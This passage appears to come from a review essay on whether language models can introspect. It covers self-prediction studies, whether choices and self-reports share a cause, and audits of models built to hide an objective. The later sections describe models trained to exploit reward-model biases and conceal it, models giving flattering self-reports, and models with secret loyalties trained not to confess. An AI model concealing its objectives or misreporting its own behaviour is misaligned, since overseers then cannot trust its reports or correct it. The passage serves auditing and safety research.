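They suggest that the models simulate their own answers. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model could compute that it would continue with "Fuji" and then report the second letter, "u". This would let it predict what it was about to write without identifying why. Simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% against 76.5%).

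Song, Hu and Mahowald object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that such an advantage in self-prediction could come from differences between the two models rather than from introspection. A model resembles itself more than any other model, so its predictions about itself should be better even if it only predicts what a similar system would do. Lindsey accepts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts. He doesn't think the advantage shows they are aware of how they process information.

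Later tests give conflicting results on whether the advantage exists outside Binder and colleagues' tasks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do, even when those models are stronger. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a small Llama model and a small Qwen model each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted itself.

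The broadest test suggests that asking an ordinary model about itself reveals little about how it behaves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured nine kinds of behaviour in models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One measure was how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure in each academic subject. They then asked the models to predict their own results. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. The correlation was higher when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28) or used other models' predictions about themselves (0.35).

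Part of the reason is that models often behave alike. They mostly find the same academic subjects difficult, for example, so a model can predict its scores without knowing anything particular about itself. Models differ much more in two tests of how well AI agents follow policies. In those tests, asking a model about itself gave better predictions than asking about AI agents in general (correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, against −0.09 and 0.02), but other models' predictions about themselves worked about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21).

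These results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, whose models had just learned a precise preference from many examples. A model may be able to report a preference like that accurately and still be poor at reporting how often it gives in to pressure.

### Do choices and reports share a cause?

Because the weights are random, the model can't report them correctly by guessing, but this doesn't explain how it does so. Training on Macbeth's choices may have given the network a negative weight on ceiling height, which it uses both to choose and to report. Or the training may have separately taught the network to avoid high ceilings and to say that it does. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities.

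Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined the internals of open models. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices for 100 characters, but not to report its weights, and tested it at two stages of training.

| Correlation of the weights inferred from its choices | Earlier stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| With the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| With the weights it reported | 0.25 | 0.83 |

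The model learned to make the choices before it could accurately report how it was making them. Smaller Qwen models given the same training also learned to make the choices, but their reports never became accurate.

Whether a model can report a trained preference seems to depend on where in the network the training stores it. Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained adapter layer by layer and found that the later version relied on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. When they trained the 14-billion-parameter model again, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. They suggest that a network can report a preference only if the preference is available before the layers that put it into words.

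They next trained 32 pairs of adapters, each pair on a new character. In each pair, one adapter started from the earlier version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the other from the later version. Both chose well, but only the one from the later version reported well. For each adapter, they estimated how much each of its parts contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

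To check these estimates, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is the best evidence so far that choices and accurate reports can share a cause. However, all the accurate reporters in this comparison started from one version of the model and all the inaccurate ones from another, so another difference between the two versions could have contributed. The scores of the two groups also overlap. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a process unrelated to its choices.

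*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a higher standard. It argues that introspection in the strong sense requires a network to represent facts about its own representations, so a shared cause isn't enough. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large, and it would be right every time without monitoring itself in any interesting way. This standard matters for claims about self-awareness, but a developer who only wants to predict a model's choices can use an accurate report even if it doesn't meet it.

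If choices and reports share a cause, an accurate report shows that the model has access to something that drives its choices. In Macbeth's case, that could be a stored weight of −80 on ceiling height or a learned description, such as "Macbeth hates high ceilings", which guides the choice much as an instruction in the prompt would. Neither is a stored utility for each condo, and a network that compares the condos feature by feature would never compute the totals of 7 and 37.

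### Why a report can be false

Suppose the model that picks the vaccine task 80% of the time says it has no preference between the two tasks. It could make this false statement, in exactly the same words, for any of three reasons. It may have no access to whatever causes the choice. It may have learned a script about itself, since developers often train models to describe themselves in certain ways. Or it may have a motive to mislead, because the truth would interfere with a goal it is pursuing.

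The earlier version of Qwen3-32B is a fairly clear case of a model that lacked access to the preferences driving its choices. It had no reason to lie about Macbeth's taste in condos, and no developer would have trained it to say anything in particular about them. Its reports became accurate after more training on choices alone.

Blandfort and Pawar's results look more like scripted answers. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. Ignorance alone shouldn't make the answers consistently more flattering when the question asks about "you" instead of "a capable AI agent".

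A wish to look good could have the same effect, so Blandfort and Pawar also tried a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true but not which ones. This didn't help where direct questions had failed, which is some evidence against deliberate concealment. Training the models on records of their own behaviour improved a few narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they behaved before the training.

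To identify a motive, researchers have to show that the model can give the true answer and that hiding it serves some goal. This is hard to show in an ordinary model, so they have built models that hide a goal.

### Finding a concealed objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified it.

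Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training and repeat it on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or answers that end with film recommendations. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited biases that the researchers had left out of this second stage, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

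At this point, the model could explain its choices. When a user asked why it had recommended documentaries after a lesson on photosynthesis, it cited biases in the reward models used in its training. The researchers then trained it not to reveal this. It now answered the same question by calling the recommendations "valuable suggestions", and it almost never disclosed the role of the biases, even when the questioner already knew about it. A lack of knowledge can't explain these answers, unless the last stage of training erased that knowledge.

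It is less clear whether the model had a motive for keeping quiet. One of the 52 biases was that reward models give very low scores to responses that admit to such flaws, so silence served the objective. But the researchers also trained the model directly to keep quiet, and a model that had only learned new answers would behave the same way. The earlier confessions are ambiguous too, because the model cited a study from the synthetic documents and may have been repeating what it had read about AI systems.

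No single kind of evidence is enough to find an objective like this one. An oddity such as chocolate in a recipe could have many causes, and the training documents show what the model could have learned but not whether it acts on what it learned. A feature inside the network can link the behavior to the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues found one that was active when their model recommended films, added needless decimal places or urged users to vote, and also when it read the documents describing these biases. The feature is an imperfect sign of the objective, since in the original Llama model it responds mainly to technical and scientific text.

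Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that tools for examining the network and searching the training data were key to finding the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' model. In one investigation, an AI agent used evidence from inside the network to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by asking the model for advice. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

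Internal evidence doesn't always help so much. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The most helpful tools used another model to write many varied prompts. Tools for examining the models' internals helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but hardly helped with those that had learned it from examples.

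Another approach is to train the model to report its own behaviours. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave many copies of a model different known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that made each copy describe its own. With this adapter, the investigator's success rate on the AuditBench models was 59%. The reports still need checking, because Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that such an adapter missed some behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own version roughly halved the rate of false reports.

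Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapter on the Llama model with the hidden objective. Without the adapter, the model reported 2 of its 52 biases over 100 questions. With it, the model reported 16, but never that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. Anyone relying on its reports would still have had to work out what the 16 biases had in common.
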